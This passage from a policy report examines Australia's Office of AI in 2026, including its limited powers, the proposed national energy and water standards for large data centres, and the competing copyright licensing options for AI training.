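The office cannot make rules that bind anyone outside government. It can help write a requirement for data centres to limit their water use, but companies have no legal duty to comply until Parliament legislates it or a minister or regulator imposes it under an existing law. A review's recommendations do not bind companies either. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published recommendations created no new duty for companies, even though the government had accepted them.

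The office also cannot compel a company to provide information. Responses to the September consultation were voluntary, so a developer could leave out how much electricity it expected to use in 2030, or what it had paid for training data, without penalty. The office would have to rely on the company wanting good relations with the government, or ask an agency with the necessary legal powers to seek the information.

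In the OpenAI case, the review followed the company's own report to the government. The PM&C terms of reference included the question of whether AI companies should have to notify the government of such incidents. A coordinating office can only recommend such a requirement.

Other departments and governments also keep control of their own decisions. Hanson cannot overrule a regulator or instruct the energy department to change its advice. If a state planning authority refuses a project that the office supports, the office cannot approve it, but it can talk to state officials or ask Albanese to raise the matter with the premier.

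This limits the office less while it is designing rules than it would afterwards. A team preparing a bill mainly needs information, good relations with other departments and access to ministers. Checking whether a data centre has kept its promises requires inspectors, legal powers to obtain records and penalties for breaking the rules. EconoTimes reported that, even for the planned AI safety regulator, the government had not decided the size of the penalties or set a timetable for the legislation by 20 November.

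## Data centres: the first rules the office must deliver

The first rules the Office of AI must help write are for large data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Electricity is the main reason for the hurry. In August 2026 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main power systems, forecast that data centres would grow from about 3 per cent of the grid's capacity to about 13 per cent by 2036, Information Age reported. That is roughly as much power as all the homes in New South Wales and Victoria use now. AEMO had previously expected data centres to reach this level after 2050.

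### The March 2026 expectations

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the government's first attempt at national conditions, *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), on 23 March. It covers new or expanded developments, including co-location sites, where customers rent space for their own equipment, and the cloud companies' very large "hyperscale" centres. It excludes small centres that a business runs on its own premises.

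The five expectations are that developers act in Australia's national interest, support the energy transition, use water efficiently, train and employ local workers, and contribute to research. The energy section is the most detailed. A new centre should secure additional clean generation or storage to offset its demand, cover its share of the cost of power lines, and be flexible about when it uses electricity. To contribute to research, the largest computing companies should give Australian start-ups and researchers access to their machines on favourable terms.

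The expectations are not legally binding, but SBS noted that they matter for getting new investments approved. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, federal regulators give priority to the proposals that best fit the expectations, and not to energy-hungry proposals that fit them poorly. Existing laws do not change.

A developer who ignores the expectations therefore breaks no rule, and risks a longer wait only if the project needs a federal decision, such as foreign investment approval or clearance under national environmental law. An Australian company building on ordinary industrial land might need neither.

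The current wording would also be hard to enforce. The department wrote that centres should use non-potable water "where possible" and "minimise" their energy demand, but a regulator cannot fine a company for using too much energy until someone sets a limit. Turning the expectations into law means setting numerical standards, deciding which centres they apply to and naming a body to check compliance.

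### The duties promised in July

In July the government promised to make many of these expectations compulsory. In the table below, the middle column comes from the March document and the last column comes from the media release Albanese issued with the two industry ministers.

| Subject | March expectation | July promise |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Secure new clean generation or storage to offset demand | A legal obligation to underwrite new power supply |
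| Grid costs | Cover a share of transmission and distribution costs | Pay the full share of connection costs |
| Flexibility | Improve flexibility and help manage peaks | Reduce power when needed to strengthen the grid |
| Water | Efficient cooling, secure sources, regular public reporting | Be as water efficient as possible |
| Location | Work with water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples | Federal and state governments to steer centres to suitable places, with local input |

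To underwrite a power supply, a data-centre company typically promises to buy the output of a planned solar or wind farm for years ahead, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it. In the speech, Albanese also wanted the new supply to be renewable and to come with "firming", meaning storage or other capacity that can fill in when solar and wind output falls. He wanted data centres to be "net-generators, not net-users", as PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks* quoted him.

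A true net-generator would supply more power than it used. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) interpreted "net-generator" to mean that operators must put as much power into the grid as they use, as did most of the later debate. The media release doesn't use the phrase, and a company could satisfy its wording by underwriting a new solar farm that covers half the company's consumption, so the bill will have to state a proportion.

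The promise on grid costs covers only part of the expense, the line that joins a data centre to the network. A big new customer can also force the network company to enlarge substations and lines further away, which other customers use and help to pay for. Energy Minister Chris Bowen has started a process to change the national electricity rules so that large users underwrite the expansion they cause, according to *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison.

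The promise on water was the weakest. The July release did not mention a cap, and an enormous centre can be highly efficient and still use a great deal of water. Cooling systems that evaporate water also generally use less power than systems that rely on air and refrigeration, so a strict water limit in a dry region may raise the electricity bill. Officials who write the water and energy rules separately could easily give a developer conflicting instructions, and catching such conflicts is a good use for a coordinating office.

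### What a 100-megawatt centre would have to match

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. Most run below their maximum, and at an average of 70 per cent the total would be 613,200. To match the full 876,000 megawatt-hours with solar power, the operator would need a solar farm with a capacity of 400 megawatts if it produced, on average, a quarter of its maximum output. A wind farm averaging 35 per cent of its maximum would need a capacity of about 286 megawatts.

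On an average day the solar farm produces 2,400 megawatt-hours and the data centre uses the same amount. Suppose the farm produces all of it within ten hours of daylight. The centre uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in that time, and the other 1,400 go to other customers. During the remaining 14 hours, the centre draws 1,400 megawatt-hours from other power stations, many of which burn coal or gas. The operator has matched 100 per cent of its consumption if it is counted over the year, but about 42 per cent if it is counted hour by hour.

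An operator using batteries to close the gap would need them to deliver 1,400 megawatt-hours every night, and they would still run short after several cloudy days. Matching every hour is therefore much more expensive than matching over a year, but annual matching leaves others to cover the evening shortfall. PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape* makes the same criticism of a centre that buys solar certificates and then draws power from the grid in the evening peak.

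Energy ministers had asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the electricity market, to work out how an obligation could operate. AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) recommends a compromise in which each new data centre would hand in certificates every year from new renewable generators to cover its consumption over the past year. These certificates already exist under a federal scheme, and each represents one megawatt-hour. Regulators would divide the day into periods, such as peak and off-peak, and the operator would need certificates from each period. If the peak ran from 5 pm to 9 pm, the 100-megawatt centre would need 146,000 certificates a year from power generated in those four hours. Midday solar would not count towards that total, and generators that can supply power in the evening could charge more.

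This still allows a windy evening in October to make up for a calm one in July. The AEMC's second recommendation addresses that by requiring operators to prove they have "firm" cover for their load, through contracts, storage or an ability to cut demand. A contract with a solar or wind farm alone would receive a low rating, and emergency generators that take no part in the market might count for little or nothing. Operators without enough cover would face financial penalties and be among the first to lose power when AEMO had to cut customers off to protect the system.

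The commission also recommended that large centres register in the electricity market so that AEMO can see their electricity use. It further recommended that network companies offer simpler connection agreements to centres that agree to be flexible or to build next to a generator.

New wind and solar farms can take longer to build than a data centre. The AEMC suggested letting operators use certificates from existing generators for a time, or make up a shortfall in later years. Both are sensible temporary measures, but in the meantime a centre adds demand to the grid without adding supply, which the policy is meant to prevent.

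### Why the federal government needs the states

The federal Parliament has no general constitutional power over land use, electricity or water, but it can make laws about trading corporations, a category that would include most companies that run large data centres. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. State, territory and local governments still make most of the practical decisions about a data centre building.

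A foreign company that wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre in western Sydney needs planning approval under New South Wales law, a grid connection under the national electricity rules, water from a state-owned utility, and probably foreign investment approval from the federal Treasurer. The local council handles residents' concerns about noise and traffic. In Victoria or South Australia, the company would face a different planning system. Gilbert + Tobin said one purpose of the national framework is to streamline these fragmented approvals.

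Governments share responsibility for electricity even at the national level. The National Electricity Law is an Act of the South Australian Parliament that the other participating states and territories apply as their own. Energy ministers from all the governments oversee it through the Energy and Climate Change Ministerial Council. The national electricity market does not reach Western Australia or the Northern Territory, so the AEMC advised those two governments to consider separately whether its recommendations suited their systems.

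In a speech on 5 August, Bowen said the federal law should set minimum renewable energy obligations that states could strengthen but not weaken, according to PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements*. He also warned that the Commonwealth would override any state that joined a "race to the bottom", Rintoul reported in *It’s on me*.

The threat has some force. A federal Act could impose the energy duty on a company wherever it built, and Parliament has wider power over the territories than over the states. But the government has also promised investors faster decisions, and overriding a state would not speed up approvals, because state planners make many of those decisions. So the office needs the states to agree on whether a state planner or a federal body checks that a project meets the standards, whether one application can serve both governments, and which regions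 have enough water and spare grid capacity.

New South Wales acted before there was an agreement. On 5 August, the day of Bowen's speech, its government released a bill that would let the state minister control access to the grid and make data centres pay for network infrastructure, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026*. A consultation paper followed on 17 August. The NSW Government wanted data centres to impose no net costs on other electricity customers. This is close to the federal aim, but the state's method was more specific. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth listed a network upgrade fee of $200,000 per megawatt and an entry bond of $30,000 per megawatt. If both applied in full, the 100-megawatt centre would pay a $20 million fee and put up a $3 million bond.

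New South Wales has therefore worked out more of the detail than the federal government. A national standard that ignored the state's charges could make companies pay twice for the same upgrade, but copying those charges might not suit a state with a less crowded grid.

### Energy ministers and National Cabinet

The disagreement about renewable energy began before the office existed. On 8 May energy ministers agreed, with only Queensland dissenting, that data centres should fully offset their demand with additional renewable generation and firming, according to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules tying data centre growth* (2026). At their next meeting, on 28 July, ministers welcomed the AEMC's advice and agreed to work on making the offset compulsory, including through certificates, the AEMC reported. Mallesons noted that the Northern Territory also dissented this time.

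The dispute then went to National Cabinet on 26 August. The leaders agreed that the federal government would work with the states and territories on consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use, and would support skills and training. The communiqué did not mention renewable energy for data centres.

Albanese presented the result as agreement. He told reporters there was "buy-in" for the national laws and that Australia would not have eight different systems, the Kyabram Free Press reported. InDaily Qld's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) instead described a back-down, in which Queensland and the Northern Territory had refused a renewables-only rule and Albanese had left room for a more "flexible" approach.

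Bowen rejected that account within days. He said the national standards would require 100 per cent renewable energy backed by firming, "without exception", and that no state or territory would get a carve-out. But he also said owners of state-owned fossil-fuel power stations could argue, case by case, for supplying a data centre, according to ESD News' *Bowen insists no ‘carve-outs’ in data centre legislation*. In *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain*, the Climate Council, an advocacy group, welcomed the national requirement but worried about the possible role for fossil-fuel power stations.

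Bowen's distinction is weak because, although an exception for state-owned generators is formally open to every state, the two governments that objected are among those with the most to gain. Queensland's government owns most of the state's coal-fired capacity, and the Northern Territory's government owns its main electricity generator. Whether the exception matters in practice depends on the test an applicant would have to pass and on whether a federal or a state minister would apply it.

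The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, considered the dispute partly irrelevant. It argued that a fossil-fuelled data-centre boom was unlikely in the north, where few people live and electricity is expensive. It saw a larger risk in New South Wales and Victoria, where data centres could be built faster than new wind and solar farms. Its argument about where companies will build is persuasive, but the office still has a problem, because a national law with an unclear exception is harder to draft and gives every other state a reason to ask for its own.

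Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a law firm briefing, that the meeting had turned a federal policy into a commitment shared by nine governments. W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) was more cautious, noting that important questions about energy sources remained. W.Media's reading fits the communiqué better, because the leaders agreed to have standards but postponed the hardest decision about what would be in them.

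### The September consultation paper

Three weeks later, on 18 September, the Prime Minister's department opened consultation on the standards and put the submission form in the Office of AI's section of its website. Submissions closed on 9 October, according to the department.

The paper's section titles show how the March expectations had changed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet proposed five requirements for large data centres:

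- make a positive contribution to the energy transition
- minimise water use
- impose no net costs on consumers and communities
- engage meaningfully with local communities and councils
- contribute to skills and training

Costs and community engagement now had their own headings. The department moved research and local capability into a separate group of conditions for AI training, along with support for creative workers and security. A company that only runs finished models for its customers might therefore avoid some duties that would apply to a company training new ones, even if their data centres are the same size.

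The size of a centre would also determine its duties. Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, described these levels:

| Size | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 30 megawatts | Outside the standards |
| 30 to 100 megawatts | Baseline energy and water requirements |
| Above 100 megawatts, or a company portfolio of 150 megawatts | Heavier obligations, including community engagement and workforce development |

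The portfolio rule would stop a company from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing its computers among several buildings. Four 40-megawatt centres would exceed the limit with a combined 160 megawatts, although none would exceed it alone. But the lower threshold leaves a gap if small sites are counted separately. A developer could build several 29-megawatt centres in the same district and put a similar load on the local grid and water supply.

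The AEMC also uses a 30-megawatt threshold in a separate draft of technical standards for connecting to the grid. The draft would apply stricter requirements only to large loads above that size, up from 5 megawatts, and would require data centres to stay connected through certain disturbances in voltage and frequency. Using one threshold in both sets of rules would be simpler for developers, but the AEMC chose its figure to protect the power system, and a data centre too small to disturb the grid can still strain a country town's water supply.

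Mills also reported that companies training frontier models in Australia could face minimum security and safety expectations, including a duty to report AI incidents to the authorities. Mandatory incident reporting was therefore already under consultation nearly two months before Albanese announced the six additional standards in November.

The paper reopened the argument about renewable energy on the day it came out. Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported that the paper had raised doubts about Labor's determination to power new centres with renewables and to limit their emissions and waste. Bowen had promised binding standards "without exception" only three weeks earlier. The department was now consulting the public on renewable energy requirements, among other topics, which is normal but hard to reconcile with a settled 100 per cent rule.

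### What industry, researchers and communities want

The department does not appear to have published the submissions or a reply to them by early December. Many of the groups with an interest in the rules had explained their positions elsewhere.

The most useful evidence from industry comes from the AEMC, which consulted more than 50 organisations for its July advice, including data-centre companies, network owners, generators and retailers. The data-centre companies understood the government's aims but preferred incentives to mandates where possible. They wanted certainty about the rules, but the commission found that the critical factors for investment were the speed of approval, construction and connection. Clear standards might attract investors, as Albanese argues, but a company gains little from them if it then waits years for a connection.

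The companies also stressed how much they differ. A firm training its own model may be able to pause the work for an hour when the grid is under strain. The landlord of a co-location site usually can't, because the computers belong to its tenants, and a hospital or bank among them would object. The AEMC accepted this point and recommended encouraging flexibility through connection agreements instead of requiring the same cuts from everyone. The July promise that centres would reduce power when needed did not distinguish between types of centre.

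Monash Energy Institute (2026) gave some support for pressing the point anyway, in a submission to a separate inquiry into AI and data centres. The researchers' modelling suggested that inflexible growth could substantially raise power system costs and the prices people pay, while modest changes to the timing of some computing work could save a lot of money. How flexible data centres will be in practice, and how rules should treat batteries and backup generators, were among the questions they said were still open. With these questions unsettled, a law that fixed one method in detail in 2027 could soon be out of date.

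Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the industry body Data Centres Australia, told SBS that without local data centre infrastructure, Australia would import foreign technology and become a "client state". The group called communities' concerns about noise, traffic and appearance legitimate, but said that planning processes and engagement could manage them, according to IT Brief Australia.

The Council of Capital City Lord Mayors wanted something firmer. It supported more digital infrastructure but warned that, without national planning and enforceable requirements, there would be pressure on water, electricity prices and the availability of renewable energy. It asked the federal government to work with states and councils on ways to require data centres to have a neutral effect on the local electricity network or help stabilise it. This differs from matching annual consumption, because a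 wind farm 500 kilometres away can offset a centre's energy use over a year without relieving an overloaded substation nearby.

Greenpeace Australia Pacific objected to the timetable. Its climate and energy head, Joe Rafalowicz, accused the government of "kicking the can down the road" and called for a moratorium on approvals until binding rules were in place, according to *PM to legislate power generation requirements for data centres, copyright protection measures* (So, 2026). The article also cited an *Australian Financial Review* report that governments were considering making operators offer financial incentives to nearby communities.

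A moratorium would stop projects that already meet the March expectations along with those that don't. But Rafalowicz identified a real weakness. The expectations cover new and expanded developments, the AEMC's recommended duties would fall on new centres, and Albanese spoke of the "next generation". A developer who expects expensive obligations in 2027 therefore has a reason to get approval in 2026. How much this matters depends on whether the law treats a centre as new from the date of its approval, its grid connection or its first day of operation.

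### Who would enforce the standards

No single regulator has the expertise to check all the standards. The AEMC's advice is the most detailed public proposal for dividing the work, although it covers only electricity.

| Requirement | Body responsible | Where the power would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from new renewable generators | Clean Energy Regulator | Preferably a change to the federal law on certificates |
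| Firm cover for the centre's load | Australian Energy Regulator | National electricity rules, and ideally the National Electricity Law |
| Registration in the electricity market | AEMO would keep the register and the Australian Energy Regulator would enforce the duties | National electricity rules |

The first of these is a matter for the federal Parliament. The others depend on the electricity rules that the states share, so much of what Albanese called a single framework may fall outside the bill that the office is helping to prepare. The AEMC acknowledged this when it left governments to choose between legislation, new electricity rules or both. The result could still feel like one system to a developer if the definitions and thresholds agree, and it is the office's job to make sure they do.

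It is less clear who would enforce the other duties. Albanese had said that limits on energy and water would be conditions of approval, which suggests that state planning authorities and water utilities would enforce them. They know the sites, but a planning authority may be reluctant to penalise a large investment it has just approved, and the eight jurisdictions could each interpret "efficient" differently. A federal regulator would be more consistent but would need inspectors in places where it has no staff. It is uncertain whether the planned AI safety regulator would have any role in overseeing power or water.

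### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. Albanese and the two industry ministers expected the standards to be "legislated early next year", while So reported that a bill would enter Parliament in the first half of 2027. The two timelines could differ by several months, because a bill can spend a long time in Parliament, particularly if a Senate committee examines it. Companies would also need time to comply once the bill passed.

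The government must first settle the thresholds and the exception for state-owned power stations, choose the enforcement bodies and agree with the states on how the federal duties fit their approvals. It must also add the model-safety standards announced in November, which involve different companies and experts. It could put everything in one bill, but a dispute over AI models could then delay the rules for data centres. Splitting the package would give up some of the simplicity the government promised.

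The two line departments have kept much of the responsibility for data centre policy. The Industry department wrote the March expectations, which remain the only national conditions until the law changes. Bowen's department still handles national energy policy. Bowen deals directly with the state energy ministers and can ask the AEMC to change the electricity rules.

He has used that route for two requests about who pays for network upgrades. At the end of October he proposed another change, which could require data centres without enough firm power to switch off to help keep the grid stable (Hannam, 2026, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*). This would carry out one of the July promises through the electricity rules. The AEMC must consult publicly before deciding on such a request, and it can do so whether or not the office's bill has reached Parliament.

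## Copyright and AI training: coordinating with the Attorney-General

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland administers the Copyright Act 1968, so the Office of AI needs her agreement, or a Cabinet decision, before it can include new copyright rules in the Australian Standards for AI.

### Why training raises a copyright question

To train a language model, a developer collects, stores and cleans an enormous amount of text, then feeds it through the model, adjusting the model to better predict what comes next. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, a University of Melbourne explainer published in Pursuit, points out that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A model therefore does not infringe copyright by learning from a thousand crime novels that the detective usually solves the case. The legal problem arises earlier, when the developer copies the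 novels to build the training collection, because only the copyright owner may make or authorise such copies.

Australian copyright law has exceptions for particular purposes, such as research or study, criticism, news reporting and parody. Commercial AI training is not among them, so a developer working in Australia generally needs permission. In the United States, AI companies rely on fair use, a broader defence that courts apply case by case.

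It also matters where the copying takes place. A company can train a model in the United States and then run it in a Sydney data centre. Australian copyright law therefore gives companies a reason to train elsewhere, but it doesn't keep Australian songs out of their models. Changing the rules for training in Australia would also do little for a songwriter whose work a company has already copied overseas.

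In its first Australian data-centre deal, Anthropic will lease part of a $32 billion hub that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC has proposed for Queensland's Western Downs, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The local council had yet to approve the hub. The magazine expected Anthropic to use the site to run its Claude models, but not to train them unless copyright law changes.

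### The exception the government ruled out

A text and data mining exception would let a developer copy protected works for automated analysis without asking the owners. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, sought views on adding one to the Copyright Act as a new "fair dealing" defence. It received 728 submissions after its interim report, and the main creative industry bodies opposed the exception, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*. In December the commission said changing copyright law would be premature and advised the government to monitor developments for three years.

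By then the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception. Rowland announced the decision on 26 October 2025 in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, saying such an exception would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". This was a policy decision and did not change the Act. Her description would not quite fit a scheme that let companies use works without permission but made them pay, and much of the later dispute has been about whether such a scheme is effectively the same exception.

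In the same release, Rowland set three subjects for the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which her predecessor Mark Dreyfus had established in December 2023. The group was to consider how companies could license works for AI, how copyright applies to material that AI generates, and whether a small claims forum could make low-value infringement cases cheaper to bring.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists more than 70 participants, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as music, film, publishing and news bodies, libraries and universities. Anthropic is not listed, but the most recent meeting on the page is from October 2025 and the company may have joined since. The 20-member steering committee includes the Tech Council of Australia and several representatives of rights holders, but no company that develops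 leading AI models.

By late November 2025 the department had circulated a consultation paper. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes the paper's three licensing options: keeping the voluntary system, creating a statutory licence, or introducing a scheme run by collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many owners and pass on the fees. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), the Copyright Agency, one of these societies, thanked the government for its leadership.

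In early July 2026, a meeting to discuss the submissions was still weeks away, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026).

### From compensation to control

In October Rowland had spoken of "ensuring creators are compensated". Albanese went further in his July speech, saying that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control of "the price and value of their work". He called anything less "theft" and promised laws that would set this out "plain as day".

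A novelist with a right to compensation gets paid whether or not she agreed to the use, but only control lets her refuse to have her books in a model or ask for more than any company will pay.

Some readers took Albanese's words as a decision. Pursuit wrote that Australia had chosen to require a licence in every case, and the law firm Hamilton Locke told clients in *No free pass for AI* that the government would protect copyright holders. Gilbert + Tobin was more careful. It wrote two days after the speech that copyright reform "remains unresolved", which turned out to be right.

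The promise is hard to reconcile with the office's task to "unlock AI training in Australia". If every owner can refuse, a company may train in Australia only on works whose owners have agreed, which the law already allows. The office could then help only by making agreements easier to reach, for example with standard contracts or better records of who owns what. If the law instead let companies use works by default, it would unlock training quickly, but creators would lose control of their works unless they opted out.

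### What the companies and creators asked for

AI companies argue that they cannot practically negotiate individually with everyone whose work they use. Anthropic had tied its A$21.6 billion investment plan to the issue and, according to So, was looking to make Australia Claude's second training base. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met politicians, financiers and data-centre developers there in March and April.

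According to So, who drew on reporting in the *Australian Financial Review*, the companies offered to pay into a fund for creators every year, much like a subscription, and to invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a text and data mining exemption from the government. A week later AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering a pool of money for content if there was a simple system for making overall deals with owners.

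OpenAI took a similar position in September. Information Age reported that its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said OpenAI "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia if negotiations could not get past the copyright barriers.

It is hard to know how much investment depends on copyright. Anthropic's Queensland lease suggests the company wants Australian computing power even under the current law. But neither Anthropic nor the government has said publicly how much of the $21.6 billion would go to running models and how much to training them.

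Artists and media companies mostly asked the government to keep the law and make AI companies obey it. In May, 18 media organisations, including News Corp, Nine and the ABC, signed a joint statement against any softening of the government's position. In July, APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, took an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures to Parliament House. The signatories wanted the government to uphold copyright law and impose consequences for unauthorised use, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

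These groups do not oppose training in Australia if companies pay for a licence. Annabelle Herd, chief executive of the record industry body ARIA, responded to Albanese's speech by telling AI companies to "get on with licensing" (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*). Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, told the companies in September, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price".

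In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, APRA AMCOS said that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This counts seriously against companies that call licensing impractical, because they can hardly know that without trying. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Google's agreement with the Australian news agency AAP, one of several deals that IT Brief Australia listed. OpenAI has agreements with The Guardian and News Corp, and Canva has one with Getty Images. Both accounts may be partly right, because a deal to show news in a chatbot's answers need not cover training.

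### The licensing options

The two things Albanese promised in July, control over use and control over price, give a simple way to compare the options.

| Option | Who would set the price | Could a creator refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The owner and the AI company | Yes |
| Voluntary collective licence | A collecting society and the company | Yes, by staying out |
| Extended collective licence | A collecting society, for non-members too | Only by opting out |
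| Statutory licence | The parties, or a tribunal if they cannot agree | No |
| Minimum number of deals | The parties to each deal; unclear for everyone else | Only by opting out |
| Paid fund | Whoever sets the contributions and payment rules | Depends on the design |

Individual licences are the best way to keep the promise. A publisher and a developer agree on which works the developer may copy, for what purpose and at what price. The objection is that a developer would need too many agreements.

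Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, rejects that objection. He pointed out that the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths regularly deal with far more suppliers, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). His comparison works well for record companies, newspapers and publishers, which control large catalogues, but less well for millions of old web pages whose authors may be impossible to find. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, asked whether smaller creators would have any meaningful bargaining power beside the large rights holders.

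A collective licence deals with some of this. APRA AMCOS could sell a developer access to its members' songs in one contract and divide the fee among them. Members would give up some say over the price in return for the society's stronger bargaining position. The licence would not cover songwriters outside the society, which is why some officials and companies want to go further.

Under an extended collective licence, a deal with a society would also cover people in the same industry who had never joined. Developers would get much wider access, but a songwriter outside the society might not know that it had sold access to her work, and she would have to act to prevent it. News Media Alliance (2026) and about 60 other media and creative bodies, mostly from overseas, called this "flipping the default" in an October letter to Albanese.

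A statutory licence removes the need for consent. Australian schools already copy books and articles under one, paying a collecting society a fee that the Copyright Tribunal can set if the two sides disagree. A statutory licence for AI training would give AI companies the certainty they want and guarantee creators some payment. It would also break both parts of the July promise, since an owner could neither refuse nor insist on a price. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international group of creative industry bodies, argued that there was no market failure to justify such a scheme. It said India had considered a statutory licence for AI training earlier in the year and had not gone ahead after strong opposition.

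Under the newer minimum-deals option, a company would first sign agreements with a certain number of rights holders. It could then train on any other Australian material that the owner had not digitally protected. This would create some licences, but the benefits would be uneven. A company that needed one more deal to reach the minimum might pay generously for it, but would then have little reason to pay anyone else. Large catalogue owners would be the obvious first choice for these deals.

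Digital protection also gives copyright owners only weak control. A website owner can publish an instruction, known as robots.txt, that asks automated programs not to copy the site. The October letter called such instructions unworkable. They apply only to the site that carries them, so a photographer's picture can still be copied from other sites that have no such instruction.

A paid fund would be the simplest option for companies. They would contribute a fixed or regular amount, and an administrator would distribute the money. It would be difficult to decide how much to collect and who gets it. If companies paid $200 million a year and the fund shared it equally among four million works, each work would earn $50, whether it was a newspaper article or a novel that took five years to write. A fairer formula would need evidence about which works had been useful in training, and developers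 rarely publish that.

Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, objected that a fund would leave creators' rights at "the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse". Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, wanted the companies to negotiate directly with content owners.

The Digital Creators Coalition argued that limiting the fund to Australians would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American rights holders. If the fund also paid foreign rights holders, much of the money would probably leave the country.

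The October signatories also cited the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. A law that opened nearly all unprotected material to any company that paid a fee would be hard to defend as a special case. These arguments come from opponents of the change, and the coalition acknowledged that the government had not released any legislative text to test them against.

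The Constitution may also be an obstacle, because it lets the federal Parliament acquire property only "on just terms". Sims warned that overseas owners might challenge the minimum-deals option or the fund on that ground. In 1993 the High Court struck down a compulsory levy on blank cassette tapes, meant to compensate copyright owners for home taping, because it was a tax and Parliament had not put it in a separate taxation Act. Careful drafting could avoid that mistake, but it would mean more work for anyone trying to produce a bill by early 2027.

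### Who has led since July

Rowland kept formal responsibility for copyright after the office opened. The government's direction became clearer two months later through a leak.

On 15 September independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of confidential consultation proposals titled "AI on Australian Terms". The proposals contained the minimum-deals option and a version of extended collective licensing, Information Age reported. Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out of AI training would have to protect it digitally. The stated principles included compensation and control for creators and certainty for everyone involved.

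Pocock said the plan "flips the protection on copyright". Shadow attorney-general Michaelia Cash described it as "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description is fair about control, because an owner who did nothing would lose the power to refuse, but less fair about money, because Rowland had been rejecting free use and both options involved some payment. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. The proposals fell well short of what Albanese had promised in July, at least on control.

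The reporting does not identify the department that wrote the proposals. Their title resembles the language of a consultation paper on the standards that came out three days later from the Prime Minister's department. The similarity is weak evidence that the Office of AI was involved, since officials across government could have used the same slogan. Rowland's department could equally have drafted the proposals after its own licensing consultation.

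Lobbyists have directed their efforts above both departments. Senior OpenAI and Anthropic executives met the government within days of the leak, and the union for journalists and performers criticised those meetings, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026). The creative bodies addressed their October letter to Albanese and copied in his principal private secretary and two senior advisers, but not Rowland or Fergus Hanson, the head of the Office of AI. Their choice of recipients shows where experienced lobbyists thought the decision would be made, but not who was doing the detailed work.

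On the public evidence, Rowland's department led the formal consultation, and the larger decision moved towards the Prime Minister and his ministers. The office may have done a great deal of drafting and negotiation privately, but it has no publicly visible copyright proposal of its own.

The options were still changing in November. Australasian Lawyer described the government as choosing between a central fund and a minimum number of agreements, and did not mention the extended collective licence from the leaked documents. *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), an article in The Point, reports that Anthropic told the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence it understood the government was considering a conditional approval "close to a form of statutory authorisation". The article is from the Australia Institute, a think tank that opposes the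 change.

Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported on 24 November that a parliamentary inquiry had backed a new way to compensate artists for AI training. The music industry remained opposed to any change. The Coalition's support could matter a lot, because Labor and the Coalition together can pass a bill through the Senate without the Greens or Pocock. But agreeing on a particular scheme is harder than agreeing that artists need a new form of payment, and Cash had attacked the September options ten weeks earlier.

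By early December the government had not chosen a licensing model or published draft copyright legislation. Its official policy was still to reject a text and data mining exception, and a developer training a model in Australia needed the same permissions as before the office opened.

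## AI safety and government's own use of AI: work that other agencies lead

Other agencies were already responsible for AI safety testing and the public service's own use of AI when the Office of AI opened in July 2026, and they still are. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet mentions neither in its description of the office. The office's mandate does include copyright, although another department administers copyright law.

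### What the AI Safety Institute does

The AI Safety Institute is part of the Industry department, so Tim Ayres is the minister responsible for it. The government announced it in November 2025, in place of an advisory body that would have developed mandatory guardrails for AI.

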